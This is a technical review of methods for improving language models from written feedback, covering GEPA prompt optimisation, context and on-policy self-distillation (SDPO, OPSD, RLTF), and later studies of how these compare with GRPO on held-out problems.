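GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, tests each lesson before keeping it. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, divide the example tasks into a training set and a validation set. The search then repeats these steps:

1. Pick a prompt from a pool, which at first contains only a plain starting prompt.
2. Run it on three training tasks and save the whole record, including the reasoning, tool output, scores and any written feedback from the grader, such as a compiler error.
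3. Give the prompt and the records to a language model, which writes a new prompt. Its instructions tell it to include facts specific to the task and any strategy that worked.
4. Run the new prompt on the same three tasks, and discard it if the average score doesn't improve.
5. Otherwise, score it on the validation set and add it to the pool.

When the allowance of episodes runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the best average on the validation set.

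In step 1, GEPA picks at random among the prompts that do best on at least one validation task, favouring those that lead on many. A prompt with a mediocre average can therefore be picked if it solves a task the others can't. Across four tasks, this gained 12.4 points over the starting prompt, compared with 6.1 when the search always revised the prompt with the best average.

One of the tested systems answers questions by searching Wikipedia more than once. Its starting prompt was only an instruction to write a search query from the question and a summary of the first search's results. GEPA added an explanation that the first search usually covers one subject and that the next should look for whatever is missing. For example, if the summary gives the population of a small parish but the question is about the wider region, the model should search for the region.

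*Beneath the Surface* (2026) later used GEPA to revise prompts, a coding agent's skills, and parts of another agent's source code.

### The comparison with GRPO

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO on Qwen3 8B, a model with 8 billion weights. GRPO used 24,000 episodes on each task.

| Task | Before | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
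| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| HoVer (finding the evidence for a claim) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (answering without leaking private data) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| AIME 2025 | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

The paper's headline figure of up to 35 times fewer episodes is based only on the 678 episodes GEPA needed to find its best prompt for IFBench. Over the whole search, GEPA used 3 to 13 times fewer.

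Most of these episodes only tested candidate prompts. On one task, GEPA matched GRPO's best validation score after just six training episodes. A single round uses six, three to read and three to test the rewritten prompt. Three pass-or-fail rewards would provide at most three bits, so the useful information must have come mostly from the text and from what the reviewing model already knew. This is the best evidence that an episode's record contains usable information missing from its reward.

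Some of that text gave GEPA information that GRPO could not learn from the score. On HotpotQA and HoVer, where GEPA's lead was largest, the feedback named the relevant documents the system had not yet found. On IFBench, it listed the instructions the answer had broken. The comparison therefore does not separate the effect of richer feedback from the effect of a different way of learning. Similarly, reflection helps people use feedback but does little without it.

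GRPO was also tested under unfavourable conditions. It trained on only 150 questions for HotpotQA and 45 for AIME, or about 530 attempts per AIME problem. Zeng and colleagues' successful runs used about 8,000 problems. Agrawal and colleagues accumulated updates for 20 steps before changing the weights, so if these are the same steps as the 500 in each run, the weights changed only 25 times. They did try several settings, and on HoVer they found a similar gap when GRPO could change all the weights. Still, GRPO barely improved on HotpotQA and got worse on IFBench, so these runs may not show what it can do with more varied problems and better tuning.

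### Later tests of GEPA

*Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (Giummarra, Baglieri et al., 2026) tested GEPA on two newer models, using Claude Opus 4.8 to write the revisions. On 250 held-out competition maths problems, DeepSeek V4 Flash rose from 85.2% to 90.8% and Qwen3.8-27B from 82.8% to 90.4%. Neither model improved on HotpotQA, but that test supplied the documents, so GEPA had no search queries to improve. The study did not include GRPO, so it doesn't show whether GEPA would still beat reinforcement learning on these models.

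Part of the maths gain came from learning what the checker accepts. For example, the prompt for DeepSeek included instructions to give exact values instead of decimals and to write multiple-choice answers in a particular form. The Qwen model seems to have improved at the maths itself, especially in intermediate algebra, where its score rose from 63.5% to 92.3% on 52 problems.

Wang and colleagues tested whether GEPA's lessons carry over to other tasks. GEPA first raised an agent's pass rate on 12 hard Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks from 62.5% to 70.8%. The researchers then added 10 new tasks, and on the combined set the revised agent scored 54.5%, below the original agent's 56.8%. The revised agent's prompt had grown from 5 lines to 103, much of it lessons named after particular tasks. After a second round of optimisation that included the new tasks, the agent scored 72.7% with a 195-line prompt.

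The revised agent succeeded in 24 of 44 attempts, one fewer than the original agent. The figures imply that on the new tasks, the revised agent passed 7 of 20 attempts and the original passed 10, a difference that could still be chance. The researchers work for RELAI.ai, whose own method won the comparison. The list of task-specific lessons is stronger evidence of overfitting than the scores.

### Where written lessons run out

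Every lesson in a prompt adds input tokens to each call. GEPA's maths prompt increased Qwen's input from about 163 tokens to 1,414. The model wrote shorter answers, but total token use still rose by 63%. A prompt also has to fit in the context, which limits how much experience an agent can accumulate this way.

A plausible lesson can be false. Giummarra and colleagues also tested SkillOpt, which edits a file of instructions and keeps an edit only if it improves the score on a selection set. For DeepSeek on HotpotQA, it tried 20 edits and kept one, which told the model to include qualifying phrases in its answers. The score rose by 0.8 points on the 100 selection questions but fell by 6.2 points on 500 new ones.

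Choosing the best of many edits makes such mistakes likely. If none of k edits helps, the best of them will still appear to gain roughly:

apparent gain ≈ (σ / √n) × √(2 ln k)

Here n is the number of test questions and σ is how much an edit's effect varies between questions. With σ at 32.3 points, 100 questions and 20 edits, luck alone would produce an apparent gain of about 7.9 points. The formula is only a rough guide, because the edits are not independent, but it shows why a gain of 0.8 points was no reason to keep an edit.

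Irrelevant text in a prompt can sharply lower a model's score. Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse to find a prompt that lowered scores without changing the task, and GEPA added trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins. GPT-5 Mini's score on AIME fell from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model began to end its responses with an empty answer template.

One advantage of leaving the weights alone is that lessons can move between models. Prompts that GEPA wrote for Qwen3 8B raised the average score of GPT-4.1 Mini, whose weights the researchers couldn't change, by 9 points. But a prompt can only direct abilities that the model already has. GRPO beat GEPA only on AIME, where practice may help more than instructions, although its lead was just 9 correct answers out of 150.

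An agent that depends on reviewing its work also has to repeat the review on every new task. In *Self-Review Reinforcement Learning (SRRL) with Cross-Episode Memory and Policy Distillation*, Amin and Yildirim (2026) object to this repetition and train the model on its corrected answers so that it no longer needs the review.

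## How is a review written into a model's weights?

Trainers write a review into the weights by teaching the model to act, without the review, as it would have acted after reading it. Researchers developed this method in three steps between 2021 and 2026. They first trained models to behave without a prompt as they would with it, then had one model score each token that another model wrote, and then had a model score its own attempts after reading feedback on them.

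### Learning to do without a prompt

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) introduced context distillation, which trains a model to behave without a prompt as it did with one. The prompt consisted of fourteen conversations in which an assistant always behaved as the researchers wanted, according to *Efficient Knowledge Injection in LLMs via Self-Distillation* (2024). The researchers wanted the effect of the prompt without having to process it each time the model ran.

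Fine-tuning the model on the fourteen conversations would make it expect more text like them, whereas using them as a prompt changes how it responds to other text. Context distillation therefore keeps a copy of the original model with the prompt in its context, and trains the model without the prompt to give each next token about the same probability as the copy does. The researchers suggested that repeating the process might resemble giving a model long-term memory, which Karpathy still found missing from agents almost four years later.

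The teacher is the copy of the model that sees the extra text, and the student is the copy that doesn't. In *Learning by Distilling Context* (2022), both start with the same weights, so the teacher's only advantage is the text in its context. The teacher gets instructions in its prompt and reasons through a task on a scratchpad before answering. The student then learns to give that answer directly, from the task alone.

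### Scoring the student's own text

A student that only copies the teacher's text never practises recovering from its own mistakes. Once it makes an error the teacher would not have made, it is in a situation its training did not cover, and it tends to make more errors. On-policy distillation, which Zhu and colleagues used to train their small add-on, avoids this by having the student write the attempt and the teacher score every token. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* compares the teacher to a chess coach who grades each of a beginner's own moves. In this analogy, a beginner trained with outcome rewards learns only who won, while one trained by imitation watches a grandmaster play positions that beginners rarely reach.

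The score for a token is:

score = log (teacher's probability ÷ student's probability)

If the student gave the token a probability of 10% and the teacher gives it 40%, the score is +1.39, using natural logarithms. If the probabilities are reversed, the score is −1.39. The training program uses these scores as advantages, so it pushes each token's probability up or down according to that token's own score.

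Thinking Machines shows this with a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The right answer is zero because the ice melts, but the student treated the question as arithmetic. The teacher, a much larger model, gave its worst scores to the tokens that began the phrases that led the student to the wrong answer. It did not penalise the wrong final answer itself, which followed naturally from the text before it.

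The teacher only reads the attempt, which takes much less computation than writing one, and it can score the attempt before the student finishes it. Thinking Machines quotes figures from Qwen's developers in which this training reached a higher AIME score than reinforcement learning and took about a tenth of the computing time.

All the new information comes from the teacher, which has to be better at the task than the student, so a company that trains the strongest model has no better model to use as a teacher. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026) addresses this by using a prompt, which can make a model better at a task without changing its weights. The teacher reads helpful text, such as optimised instructions or notes from earlier attempts, and scores what the student writes without seeing that text. This could remove the need to include long prompts, like the ones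 GEPA writes, each time the model runs.

### A model that scores its own attempt

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, use feedback on a particular attempt as the helpful text. Their method, SDPO (self-distillation policy optimization), works as follows:

1. The model attempts a problem several times, as in GRPO.
2. The environment returns written feedback on each attempt, such as an error message.
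3. The training program gives the model the problem and the feedback, followed by the old attempt as though the model were writing it now. The model computes a new probability for every token.
4. Training moves the model's probabilities without the feedback towards its probabilities with the feedback.

The teacher doesn't write a corrected answer. It only shows how likely the model would have been to write each token of the old answer if it had known what the feedback says. The loss, which training tries to make as small as possible, is:

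loss = sum over all positions t of KL(student at t ‖ teacher at t)

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are:

KL(p ‖ q) = sum over all tokens v of p(v) × log [p(v) ÷ q(v)]

Here p(v) is the student's probability that the next token is v, and q(v) is the teacher's. The result is zero if the two probabilities are equal for every token and positive otherwise. Training treats the teacher's probabilities as fixed because the model could otherwise also reduce the loss by learning to ignore the feedback.

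Hübotter and colleagues show that reducing this loss amounts to a policy gradient in which every possible token v, at every position, has its own advantage:

A(v) = log [probability of v with the feedback ÷ probability of v without it]

In their example, the model has to write a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. It answers with `range(1, n + 1)`, which gives 1 through n because Python stops just before the second number. The feedback is "Don't include n." The right code is now `range(1, n)`, so the model should have closed the bracket after `n` instead of writing `+ 1`.

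The paper shows the scores as colours, with the teacher's disagreement concentrated on a few tokens. To see the arithmetic, suppose that the student had given "+" a probability of 95% at that point and the closing bracket 5%, and that the feedback changes these to 10% and 90%. The advantage of "+" is log(0.10 ÷ 0.95) = −2.25, and that of the bracket is log(0.90 ÷ 0.05) = +2.89. The KL divergence at this position is 0.95 × 2.25 − 0.05 × 2.89, or about 1.99. GRPO would treat the same tokens very differently:

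| Token | GRPO, 2 of 8 attempts correct | GRPO, none correct | SDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| The function's name | −0.25 | 0 | about 0 |
| "+" after the n | −0.25 | 0 | −2.25 |
| Closing bracket after the n (not written) | none | none | +2.89 |

SDPO also raises the probability of the right token, which the model never wrote, and the model can still learn when every attempt in the group fails. To save memory, SDPO computes separate advantages for only the student's 100 or so most likely tokens at each position and combines the rest.

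### What goes into the teacher's prompt

For programming tasks, the feedback looks like the report a coding website gives after a failed submission. One example shows a division by zero, the line where it happened and the input that caused it. If another attempt at the same problem passed, the teacher's prompt also includes that attempt as a sample solution.

The prompt leaves out the failed attempt, although the teacher goes on to score it. Including the attempt makes the teacher more likely to repeat its own mistake. When the researchers had the teacher write new answers as a test, 30% produced the same result as the failed attempt if the prompt included it, compared with 10% if it didn't.

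The teacher and student share weights, so the teacher also changes during training. Training eventually broke down when the teacher could change freely, so the researchers used either a slow-moving average of the student's weights or a blend of the current and original models as the teacher.

The direction of the KL divergence also matters. SDPO weights each token by the student's probability. Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad, in *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026), prove that such an update can make worse choices more likely even when the teacher earns higher rewards than the student. The same is true of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric alternative that Hübotter's group found more stable. Agrawal's group proposes weighting tokens by the teacher's probabilities instead. Their method also passes later disagreements back to the earlier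 decisions that led to them, whereas SDPO compares the two sets of probabilities one position at a time.

### Learning from a solution or a demonstration

*Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives the teacher a reference solution instead of feedback on the attempt. If the task is to find the derivative of 3x² + 2x − 5 at x = 2, the student sees only the problem. The teacher also sees a solution, which says that the derivative is 6x + 2 and equals 14 at x = 2, and an instruction to solve the problem in its own way. The teacher then scores the student's attempt.

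With this method, OPSD (on-policy self-distillation), the teacher's and student's probabilities differed most on a small set of tokens that affect only style, not the mathematics, and these tokens dominated the training signal. The researchers therefore capped how much any single token could add to the loss. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a critical review, notes that OPSD also differs from SDPO in keeping its teacher fixed at the original weights.

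A reference solution can also be a poor guide to a student's attempt. It may take a different route from the start, which can lead the teacher to mark down correct steps. Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, compared reference solutions with a critique that follows the student's attempt step by step. The critique changed the scores mainly at the steps where the reasoning failed.

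*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) uses the method to teach a model new skills without damaging its old ones. The teacher's prompt includes an expert's answer to the same request and asks the teacher for its own response. In a test where a model with 7 billion weights had to call the right software tool, it succeeded on 42% of requests without the expert's answer and 100% with it, which is not surprising because the answer contains the right call. The teacher also stayed closer to the original model than a model fine-tuned on the same answers did (a KL divergence of 0.68 against 1.26). This result is more informative, because smaller changes tend to erase fewer existing skills.

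Shenfeld and colleagues also interpret an attempt's total score, log [probability with the demonstration ÷ probability without it], as a reward that nobody had to design. The reward is high if seeing the expert's answer makes the model more likely to write that attempt.

### Learning from a second attempt

Other methods have the model write a corrected answer. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a judge model with 235 billion weights criticises the first attempt of a model with 8 billion. The smaller model reads the criticism and tries again. Rewarding both attempts in the ordinary way mostly teaches the model to use criticism, which its users won't supply, and hardly improves the first attempt.

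Their first method, RLTF-SD, therefore trains the model to write the second attempt from the original question alone. The size of the push is:

advantage = reward of the second attempt − average reward of the first attempts

Suppose two of eight first attempts are correct, and criticism makes all eight second attempts correct. Each second attempt then has an advantage of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 over the first attempts' average reward. If the baseline were the average of the second attempts, as in ordinary GRPO, every advantage would be 0 and the model would learn nothing from the criticism.

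RLTF-FM, the other method, trains the model to predict the judge's criticism of the model's answers, much as ECHO trains an agent to predict the terminal's responses. After training, the model can criticise its own answers without the judge.

In Amin and Yildirim's self-review reinforcement learning, the model reviews its own attempts, without a separate judge. It makes three attempts at a problem and writes a review only if all of them fail. It then tries again with the review in its prompt. If the new attempt succeeds, the review goes into a memory that the model can consult when writing later reviews, and the model learns to write the successful answer from the problem alone. The review gets the same reward as the attempt that follows it. Amin and Yildirim limit reviews to failures partly because too many revised attempts early in training would make the training text unlike what the model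 writes by itself.

*Learning with Rare Success but Rich Feedback via Reflection-Enhanced Self-Distillation* (2026) has the model diagnose its failures and keep a playbook of lessons, which then informs the teacher. *Unifying Group-Relative and Self-Distillation Policy Optimization via Sample Routing* (2026) uses GRPO on correct attempts and self-distillation on failed ones.

### A correction at one point in a long episode

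Cursor, which makes a programming tool, used self-distillation to train Composer 2.5, a coding model it released in May 2026. Cursor explains in *Introducing Composer 2.5* that its training episodes can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, so the final reward is a noisy guide to where something went wrong.

Suppose the model tries to call a tool that doesn't exist. It gets the error "Tool not found", then makes hundreds of valid calls and finishes the task. The mistake barely affects the final reward, and if the attempt succeeds, GRPO reinforces the bad call too.

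To correct this, the trainers insert a hint at the faulty turn, such as a reminder that lists the available tools. With the hint in its context, the model is less likely to call the wrong tool and more likely to call a valid one. Training then moves the model's probabilities without the hint towards its probabilities with the hint, for that turn only. If the hint cuts the probability of the wrong tool from 60% to 1%, the advantage of the wrong tool's name is log(0.01 ÷ 0.60) = −4.1.

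The outcome reward still applies to the whole episode, so the two signals can disagree about the same tokens, and their relative weights determine which prevails. Cursor used such hints for tool errors, coding style and how the model communicates. Its announcement leaves out how the trainers find the faulty turns and how much of the improvement came from this technique.

### Where the extra information comes from

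The methods differ most in who or what knows something that the student doesn't:

| Method | What the model reads during training | Source of the new information |
|---|---|---|
| Hübotter and colleagues | Error messages, or another attempt that passed | The program that runs and checks the code |
| Zhao and colleagues | A reference solution | Whoever wrote the solution |
| Shenfeld and colleagues | A demonstration | The expert |
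| Song and colleagues | Criticism of its attempt | A much larger model, plus the outcome rewards |
| Amin and Yildirim | Its own review | The checks on its attempts |
| Cursor | A hint at one turn | Whoever or whatever picks the turn and writes the hint |

Schulman's one-bit limit comes from the pass-or-fail advantage, so it doesn't apply to most of these methods. SDPO computes its advantages from the feedback, so an update can contain as much information as the feedback does, perhaps dozens of bits for an error message. Cursor's hint probably repeats a list of tools the model already had, but it also identifies the turn that needs correcting. Picking out one turn among 300 takes about 8 bits.

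With Amin and Yildirim's method, and with SDPO when the environment returns only a pass or fail, the outside world supplies at most one bit per attempt. The rest of the training signal comes from the model's existing ability to see why one answer worked and another didn't. These methods can use the bit better, for example by attributing a failure to one line instead of the whole program, but they can't supply a fact the model lacks.

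A reference solution may also contribute less than it seems to. Ichihara, Iwase and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?*, repeated Zhao and colleagues' method but showed the teacher a worked solution to a different maths problem. The student improved about as much, and often more. It can't have been learning the answer to its own problem, so it was probably learning a way of working that any good mathematical example brings out in the teacher. Physics solutions, however, made the student's answers worse and often endlessly repetitive.

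### When the model misreads the feedback

SDPO trains the model's misreadings of feedback into its weights. Suppose the model took "Don't include n" to mean that the function should have no input called n. The teacher would then assign a low probability to the n in the function's first line, which was correct, and might assign a high probability to the plus sign. SDPO's loss doesn't include the reward, so the reward would not correct the mistake. More episodes would not average it out if the model misread similar feedback in the same way each time.

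Feedback can also mislead a model that reads it correctly. Most people would expect "all numbers from 1 to n" to include n, so the original answer was reasonable. Training on that feedback makes the model more likely to leave n out for everyone who asks.

Methods with a second attempt have some protection against misread criticism, because they check the second answer. If that answer is wrong, Amin and Yildirim's method doesn't imitate the attempt. In RLTF-SD, if a quarter of first attempts were correct, the wrong second attempt gets an advantage of 0 − 0.25 = −0.25, which trains the model to make it less likely. Cursor's outcome reward is a much weaker check on a bad hint, since one turn among hundreds rarely decides the result.

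Even a teacher that understands the feedback can reward or penalize the wrong tokens. *Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value* (Nguyen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a correct solution to 2z + 3 = 11 that gets a negative total score because the teacher would have worded the same steps differently. The score measures how much the feedback changes the model's preference for a token, but trainers want to know how much the token changes the chance of success.

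In one ideal case the two match. If the teacher's probabilities were exactly those of the student's successful attempts, then by Bayes' rule:

A(v) = log (pass rate after writing v ÷ pass rate before)

A token that raised the pass rate from 20% to 50% would score log 2.5, or +0.92. But a model that has read a helpful comment doesn't necessarily write the way it does in its own successful attempts. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the comment's length, format and wording also affect the probabilities.

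One suggested test is to average the scores over each attempt and see whether correct attempts score higher than incorrect ones. On AIME problems, with a model of 20 billion weights, the score compared the effect of a helpful explanation with that of a plausible wrong one. A correct attempt outscored an incorrect one 50.5% of the time, which is no better than chance. On biology questions, with a different model and the right answer as the extra text, the figure was between 81% and 92%. Trainers can run this test before they train on the scores.

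The teacher's confidence can also cause harm. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, counted words such as "wait", "maybe" and "check" in a model's answers to maths problems. The model used about 183 of them per answer on average when it worked alone, and about 9 when it could see a full solution. A teacher that has the answer has little need to express doubt, so it gives low scores to the student's expressions of doubt. The student learns to sound equally sure without having the answer, and loses some of the checking that would have caught its mistakes.

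Hübotter and colleagues acknowledge that SDPO's advantages are biased in a way that GRPO's are not, and that small models, which are worse at interpreting feedback, can do better with plain GRPO. They also tried a weighted sum of the two advantages, with 90% of the weight on GRPO's. This helped the smallest model but slightly hurt the larger ones, for which SDPO's feedback-based advantages were already a better training signal than the reward.

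## Does learning from written feedback beat learning from outcomes?

Written feedback beat outcome rewards in the first published tests, but much of the lead disappeared when other researchers tested the trained models on problems not used in training. Methods that keep the outcome reward and adjust it with extra information have mostly done better, usually by a few percentage points.

### The first results

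SDPO trains a model to match the predictions it makes after reading feedback. Hübotter and colleagues tested it on LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 131 recent programming-contest problems. Qwen3-8B solved 27.9% of them before training, 41.2% after GRPO and 48.8% after SDPO. SDPO reached GRPO's final score with a quarter as many attempts.

Unlike GRPO, SDPO uses the feedback and gives each token its own advantage. To separate the two effects, the researchers averaged SDPO's advantages over each attempt, so every token in an attempt got the same advantage. This version did worse than full SDPO but still beat GRPO, which suggests that both differences helped. The content of the feedback also mattered. Partway through training, the model scored 39.9% when the teacher saw only messages such as runtime errors, 42.6% when it saw only a successful attempt at the same problem, and 48.3% when it saw both.

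SDPO also scored higher on science questions and tool use, 70.2% to 66.6%. The environment for these tasks returned only right or wrong, so the teacher was given a successful attempt instead of written feedback. Nearly all of the lead came from chemistry. On the other three sciences and tool use, both methods' reported scores average about 67%.

Song and colleagues had larger gains to report. Their 235-billion-weight judge criticised the answers of an 8-billion-weight model, and the model then learned to write the corrected answer straight away (RLTF-SD) or to predict the criticism (RLTF-FM). The table shows the percentage of first attempts that were correct:

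| Task | Before | GRPO | GRPO with criticism and a second attempt | RLTF-SD | RLTF-FM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (a logic puzzle) | 5.8 | 37.3 | 35.2 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
| Shortest Path | 3.4 | 38.5 | 38.4 | 83.0 | 90.5 |
| Binary Matrix | 0.1 | 12.5 | 95.0 | 97.6 | 97.8 |
| MATH500 | 37.6 | 52.6 | 52.3 | 54.8 | 56.7 |
| AIME 2024 | 2.5 | 5.8 | 2.5 | 8.8 | 8.3 |

The maths rows come from models trained on a separate collection of problems. The gains in maths are a few points, compared with more than 40 on two of the puzzles. The researchers note that feedback helped most where the test tasks closely resembled the training tasks.

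RLTF-SD did much worse when the criticism was replaced with the sentence "Your previous answer was correct" or "incorrect", so the model was learning from the content of the criticism and not just from having a second attempt. But the critic was a far stronger model than the student, so the experiment shows that a small model can learn from a strong critic's comments, not that a model can teach itself by reviewing its own work.

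### Tests on new problems

Hübotter and colleagues used SDPO to train a model on all 131 coding problems with half of each problem's test cases, then graded it on the same problems with all the test cases. Coding contests commonly hold back tests in this way, which catches programs that satisfy only the visible tests, but this design can't show whether the model has become better at programming.

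Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?*, divided the problems into two equal halves, trained on one half and tested on the other. They ran each method four times for 200 steps on three models. The changes in the percentage of problems solved were:

| Model | GRPO, new problems | SDPO, new problems | SDPO, practised problems with unseen tests |
|---|---|---|---|
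| Qwen3-8B | +3.7 | −2.5 | +18.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | +4.9 | −0.5 | +17.2 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | +2.6 | −9.9 | +16.7 |

Models trained with SDPO did learn to write correct programs for the problems they practised, since most of their gain carried over to unseen test cases, but they did not get better at other problems. Adhinarta and colleagues also reproduced the lead that Hübotter and colleagues had reported for SDPO. After 80 steps, about where the original runs had stopped, SDPO was ahead of GRPO on the practised problems for all three models. GRPO overtook it on both Qwen models after about 160 steps.

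GRPO's gains on new problems are modest. The new problems are half of a set of 131, or about 65, so a gain of 3.7 points is two or three problems. Most of what GRPO learned was also specific to the problems it practised. A larger training set might help both methods. Still, GRPO improved all three models on new problems, while SDPO improved none of them.

The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B separately on biology, chemistry, materials science, physics and tool use, and tested each trained model on all five. On the subject each model had trained on, average scores were close, at 66.1% for SDPO and 67.0% for GRPO, and SDPO again clearly won only in chemistry. Training on any of the sciences with SDPO lowered the average score on the other four subjects by 7.1 to 16.6 points, while GRPO raised it by 0.9 to 1.6. Training on physics with SDPO reduced the tool-use score from 57.9% to 12.5%, although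 the four runs varied widely. Training on tool use had the opposite effect, as SDPO raised the average score on the other subjects by 0.9 points and GRPO lowered it by 2.1.

Hübotter and colleagues had looked for this kind of damage and found little. After coding practice, the average score on four unrelated tests fell from 43.5 to 42.4 with SDPO and to 41.8 with GRPO. The two studies differ in what the model practised and for how long. Also, for science and tool use, Hübotter and colleagues reported each run's highest score, while Adhinarta and colleagues reported the final score. This matters if a model improves quickly and then declines, as the model trained with SDPO did on several subjects it had not practised.

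### Does the model use the extra information?

Zhao and colleagues' method, OPSD, gives the teacher a reference solution. The original experiments used Qwen3 models, which can either reason at length before answering or answer directly. Only the teacher reasoned, which gave it a second advantage over the student. Adhinarta and colleagues varied the two advantages separately, giving the teacher the right solution, no solution, or the solution to a different problem, and turning its reasoning on or off.

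When the trained Qwen3-8B could reason at test time, the choice of solution made almost no difference. The average over three maths contests rose from 63.1% to 65.0% with the right solution, 65.3% with none and 65.1% with the wrong one. When it had to answer directly, the results were:

| What the teacher saw | Teacher reasoned | Teacher answered directly |
|---|---|---|
| The right solution | 33.1% | 19.5% |
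| No solution | 44.6% | 20.4% |
| A solution to another problem | 33.2% | 19.1% |

The untrained model scored 19.3%, so nearly all of the gain came from a teacher that reasoned. The right solution helped no more than a wrong one. Ichihara and colleagues similarly found that a worked solution to a different problem helps about as much. The students had learned to reason in the mode meant for direct answers, and many of their responses contained a marker that closes a block of reasoning, although no block was open.

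Another test compared the directions in which the methods change the weights. For a small step:

change in pass rate on new problems ≈ η × |g| × |h| × cos(g, h)

- η is the size of the step.
- g is the change that a method makes to the weights, and |g| is its length.
- h is the direction that raises the pass rate on new problems fastest, and |h| is its length.
- cos(g, h) is 1 if the two point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

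Adhinarta and colleagues estimated h by computing GRPO's update on the new problems. On the coding problems, the cosine for GRPO's training update was +0.12 for Qwen3-8B, +0.07 for Qwen3-14B and +0.42 for Olmo. SDPO's cosines for the same models were −0.17, +0.01 and +0.06. In mathematics, all 24 versions of OPSD they tried on Qwen models had negative cosines.

Self-distillation's updates were steadier than GRPO's, as its inventors intended. They scored at most 0.05 on a measure of variation between runs, compared with 1.97 to 4.11 for GRPO. But steady updates can be worse than noisy but useful ones if they move the model in an unhelpful direction.

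The comparison somewhat favours GRPO, because GRPO's own update defined the right direction. It also covers only small steps from the starting weights. OPSD with a reasoning teacher had a negative cosine on Qwen3-8B but still raised the direct-answer score by more than 13 points, so the measure can miss a large change in how a model works.

### Shorter reasoning

Hübotter and colleagues counted it as a benefit that SDPO's answers were, on average, less than a third as long as GRPO's. On one chemistry question, the model trained with GRPO wrote 5,549 tokens, including 25 uses of "Wait" and a statement that it was going in circles, and chose the wrong option. The model trained with SDPO chose the right option in 764 tokens.

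Models may need some of that hesitation to solve harder problems. In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) trained five reasoning models with a teacher that saw the full solution. All five then scored 0.8 to 6.4 points lower on competition maths. The trained models matched or beat the originals when limited to 4,000 to 8,000 tokens. They did worse with limits of 32,000 tokens or more, where the original models kept working on hard problems and the trained ones stopped sooner.

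Showing the teacher the solution seems to hurt the student. Qwen3-1.7B's score rose from 37.2% to 39.2% when a larger model taught it without seeing the solution, but fell to 35.0% when the same teacher saw the solution. A teacher that saw only the final answer did less harm than one that saw the full working.

In one attempt that reached the right answer, the student wrote "but" as it reconsidered a step. The teacher with the solution gave that word a score of −12.7, meaning it assigned the word a probability about 330,000 times lower than the student did. Training on scores like these made the five models check, backtrack and hedge less often, even after allowing for their shorter answers. Kaur and colleagues say they have not shown that this change caused the models' lower scores.

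Their result seems to conflict with the small gains that Adhinarta and colleagues saw when Qwen3-8B could reason at test time. The results probably differ because Adhinarta's students answered directly during training. Kaur and colleagues found that a model trained that way scored the same as before training when it later had to reason.

The teacher may also fail to tell right attempts from wrong ones, as it did in Nguyen and colleagues' test on AIME problems. According to Adhinarta and colleagues, Harne and colleagues found in 2026 that a teacher with a reference solution is strongly biased towards that solution. *CEPO* (2026), which proposes a competing method, reports that both SDPO and OPSD ended with lower scores than the untrained model on four of the paper's five benchmarks.

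### Fewer kinds of answer

Karpathy warned Patel that a model's reflections are so alike that training on many of them would make its output even less varied, even if each one looks fine.

Adhinarta and colleagues measured something close to this by having Qwen3-14B write eight programs for each practised problem and counting how many differed in structure. The model wrote fewer distinct programs after SDPO than after GRPO. The SDPO model was also slightly less accurate on the practised problems at that point, solving 51.9% against 54.1% for the GRPO model.

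SDPO's design suggests a reason. Once one attempt at a problem passes, the teacher can read it while scoring the failed attempts, which pulls them all towards the same program. Hübotter and colleagues saw a related effect when they put the failed attempt into the teacher's prompt. The entropy of the student's predictions, which measures how spread out they are, fell from 0.38 to 0.23.

SDPO trains on probabilities, not on written reflections, so this result supports Karpathy's concern only by analogy. The program count also covers only one kind of task. But the result is in the direction he predicted, and a model that has stopped trying different approaches has less to learn from on the next problem.

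### A different loss

One response is to keep self-distillation and change how it compares the student with the teacher. Agrawal and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger*, trace the failure to SDPO's loss. They describe a choice between three actions with rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. Suppose the probabilities are:

| Action | Reward | Student | Teacher | Student after a small SDPO step | Student after a small step with their loss |
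|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 1 | 10% | 55% | 13% | 14.5% |
| Mediocre | 0.5 | 60% | 5% | 52% | 54.5% |
| Bad | 0 | 30% | 40% | 35% | 31% |
| Average reward | | 0.40 | 0.575 | 0.39 | 0.42 |

The teacher is better than the student, but SDPO's step makes the student worse. The teacher gives the mediocre action a much lower probability than the student does, so SDPO makes the student choose it less. Most of the freed probability goes to the bad action, because the student already chose that one more often than the excellent one. The proposed loss changes each action's probability in proportion to the gap between the teacher's probability and the student's, so a small step towards a better teacher always raises the average reward in this setting.

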